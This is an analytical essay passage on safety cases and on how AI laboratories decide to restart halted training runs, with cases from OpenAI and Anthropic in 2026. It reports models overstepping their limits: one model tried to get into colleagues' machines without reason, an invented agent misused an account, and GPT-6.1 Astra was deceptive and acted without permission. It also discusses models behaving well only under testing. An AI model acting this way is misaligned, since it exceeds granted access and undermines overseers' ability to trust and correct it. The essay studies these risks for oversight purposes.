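People who write a safety case usually want it to reach a particular conclusion. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently prepared safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that work on the case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and that the case had left about 40 per cent of the listed hazards open. A team that wants to restart its run could make a similar assumption if the model had behaved well for weeks before one apparently isolated failure.

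An honest team can also leave out a danger it has not thought of. Mowshowitz worries about any method that lists risks and deals with them one by one, and doubts that OpenAI's full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI accepts part of this. It acknowledges that these cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Specialists in safety assurance have criticisms too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

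The reply to critics of safety cases is that a laboratory will decide whether to restart even without one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. A team with no written case may have overlooked the same dangers as a team with one, and a critic would find the omissions harder to notice. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand.

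This reply is fairly convincing when the laboratory knows what went wrong. Reviewers can check whether a password still works, but it is much harder to check a claim that a model won't deceive its developers, because the model may have behaved well only during testing. Mowshowitz suggests counting an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevents it or the model abandons it. Under that rule, an agent that tried the deleted password would trigger an investigation even though the login failed.

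### The grounds for restarting in 2026

The companies gave different grounds for resuming work, and most of the specific ones came after the halt:

| Halted or held work | Ground for restarting | When the test was stated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-running model | Replay of past failures against new safeguards | After the halt; published after the restart |
| OpenAI: inference with code or internet tools | Review of each workload | After the halt |
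| OpenAI: Astra work | Meeting stricter security requirements | General requirement in 2025; specific controls during the halt |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests first | After the delay began; published ten days before the run went ahead |
| OpenAI: September pause | Repairs and simulated attacks | After the halt; details published 22 days after the restart |
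| Anthropic: next pretraining run | Satisfactory progress by January | Before the planned start, without a published measure |

Replay is the most direct test of whether a repair would have prevented a known failure. But OpenAI notes that the long-running model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour each time, partly because the company could not recreate the original conditions exactly. A clean replay might therefore mean that the safeguard worked or that the model never tried. OpenAI also decided for itself which misses were "low-severity". In one, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to get into colleagues' machines without a good reason. The attempt failed, but the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had also gone into systems they should not have entered.

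Reviewing each workload separately lets harmless jobs resume without waiting for dangerous ones, but it requires many decisions, and outsiders can't tell whether reviewers applied the same standard to all of them. OpenAI wrote that it defined stronger security requirements over the weeks after the breach, so some jobs may have resumed before those requirements were final. Astra is a partial exception because OpenAI had, since 2025, required sufficient safeguards during development at the Critical level, though it had not said what would be sufficient.

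Smaller runs can reveal new problems, which a replay is unlikely to do. But a good result from a small run could be misleading if new behaviour appears only in larger runs, as OpenAI's remark about emerging complexity suggests it might. OpenAI published no pass mark or results for the small runs.

The main public evidence about the September pause is OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which came out too late for critics to challenge before the restart.

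Anthropic announced its condition in advance, but the company can decide in January what "satisfactory" means. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether AI can be built safely is a much larger question than whether the security work has gone well enough to start one run.

Before any halt, a laboratory can decide who will review a restart, what kinds of evidence they need and what happens if they disagree. It can't write a detailed test of the repair until engineers have found the cause of the halt, but it can still set the pass mark before anyone sees how the repaired system performs. OpenAI has not published such a pass mark for any of its 2026 restarts, though it may have set one privately in some cases.

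### Who decides, and for how long

The FDA both orders and lifts clinical holds, which works because the agency doesn't lose money while a trial is idle. In a laboratory, the engineer who halts a run may have too little time or knowledge to judge the repair, and the executive responsible for the run has a deadline to meet. A laboratory could require approval from a senior reviewer who isn't responsible for the run's schedule, and invite the engineer to write the case against restarting. The engineer who saw the danger would then stay involved without having to decide alone when a costly project can continue.

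A halt with no time limit can outlast its reason. The first federal pause on gain-of-function funding, for example, lasted more than three years. Automatic expiry prevents that, but a run can then restart because somebody was too busy to review it, and people who want a restart can get one by delaying the review. Expiry is reasonable for a short precautionary pause when nobody has found a breach. For a confirmed failure, the FDA's arrangement is better, because the reviewer has a deadline but the work stays stopped until there is an answer. If a laboratory's reviewers miss their deadline, the decision could go to the board's safety committee.

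### How much to restart, and from where

Restarting everything at once makes sense if the halt was a false alarm. After a real failure, restarting in stages limits the damage if the repair doesn't work. The US government restored access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in stages, and Lehane reports that OpenAI made Astra pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use.

A staged return is less useful as a test of the repair. In the invented run, agent 317's misuse of the account was the only such case in about 20,000 attempts. If the laboratory restarted with 50 agents for one day, they would make 600 attempts, and there would be about a 97 per cent chance of seeing no misuse even if the repair had done nothing. The laboratory would also lose 10,800 agent-hours, or 5.5 per cent of the planned total. The stage could still be worthwhile, because fewer agents can do less harm while staff watch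 them, but the laboratory shouldn't treat a day without misuse as proof that the repair worked.

The laboratory also has to choose a checkpoint. Resuming from the latest one saves the most work, but if the model learned during training to look for unauthorised accounts, it may still have that habit when resumed from there. Going back to the day 4 checkpoint, saved at the end of that day, would discard about 37,000 agent-hours, or 19 per cent of the planned run. The earlier model had passed two sets of planned tests, but it could learn the same habit again unless the team also changed the tasks or the scoring.

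OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. After shelving the release, the company said it hoped to reuse the base model for further reinforcement learning, according to Mowshowitz's account of the decision. That would avoid repeating the expensive pretraining. It might not remove the deception, depending on where the deception came from, and OpenAI has not published an explanation.
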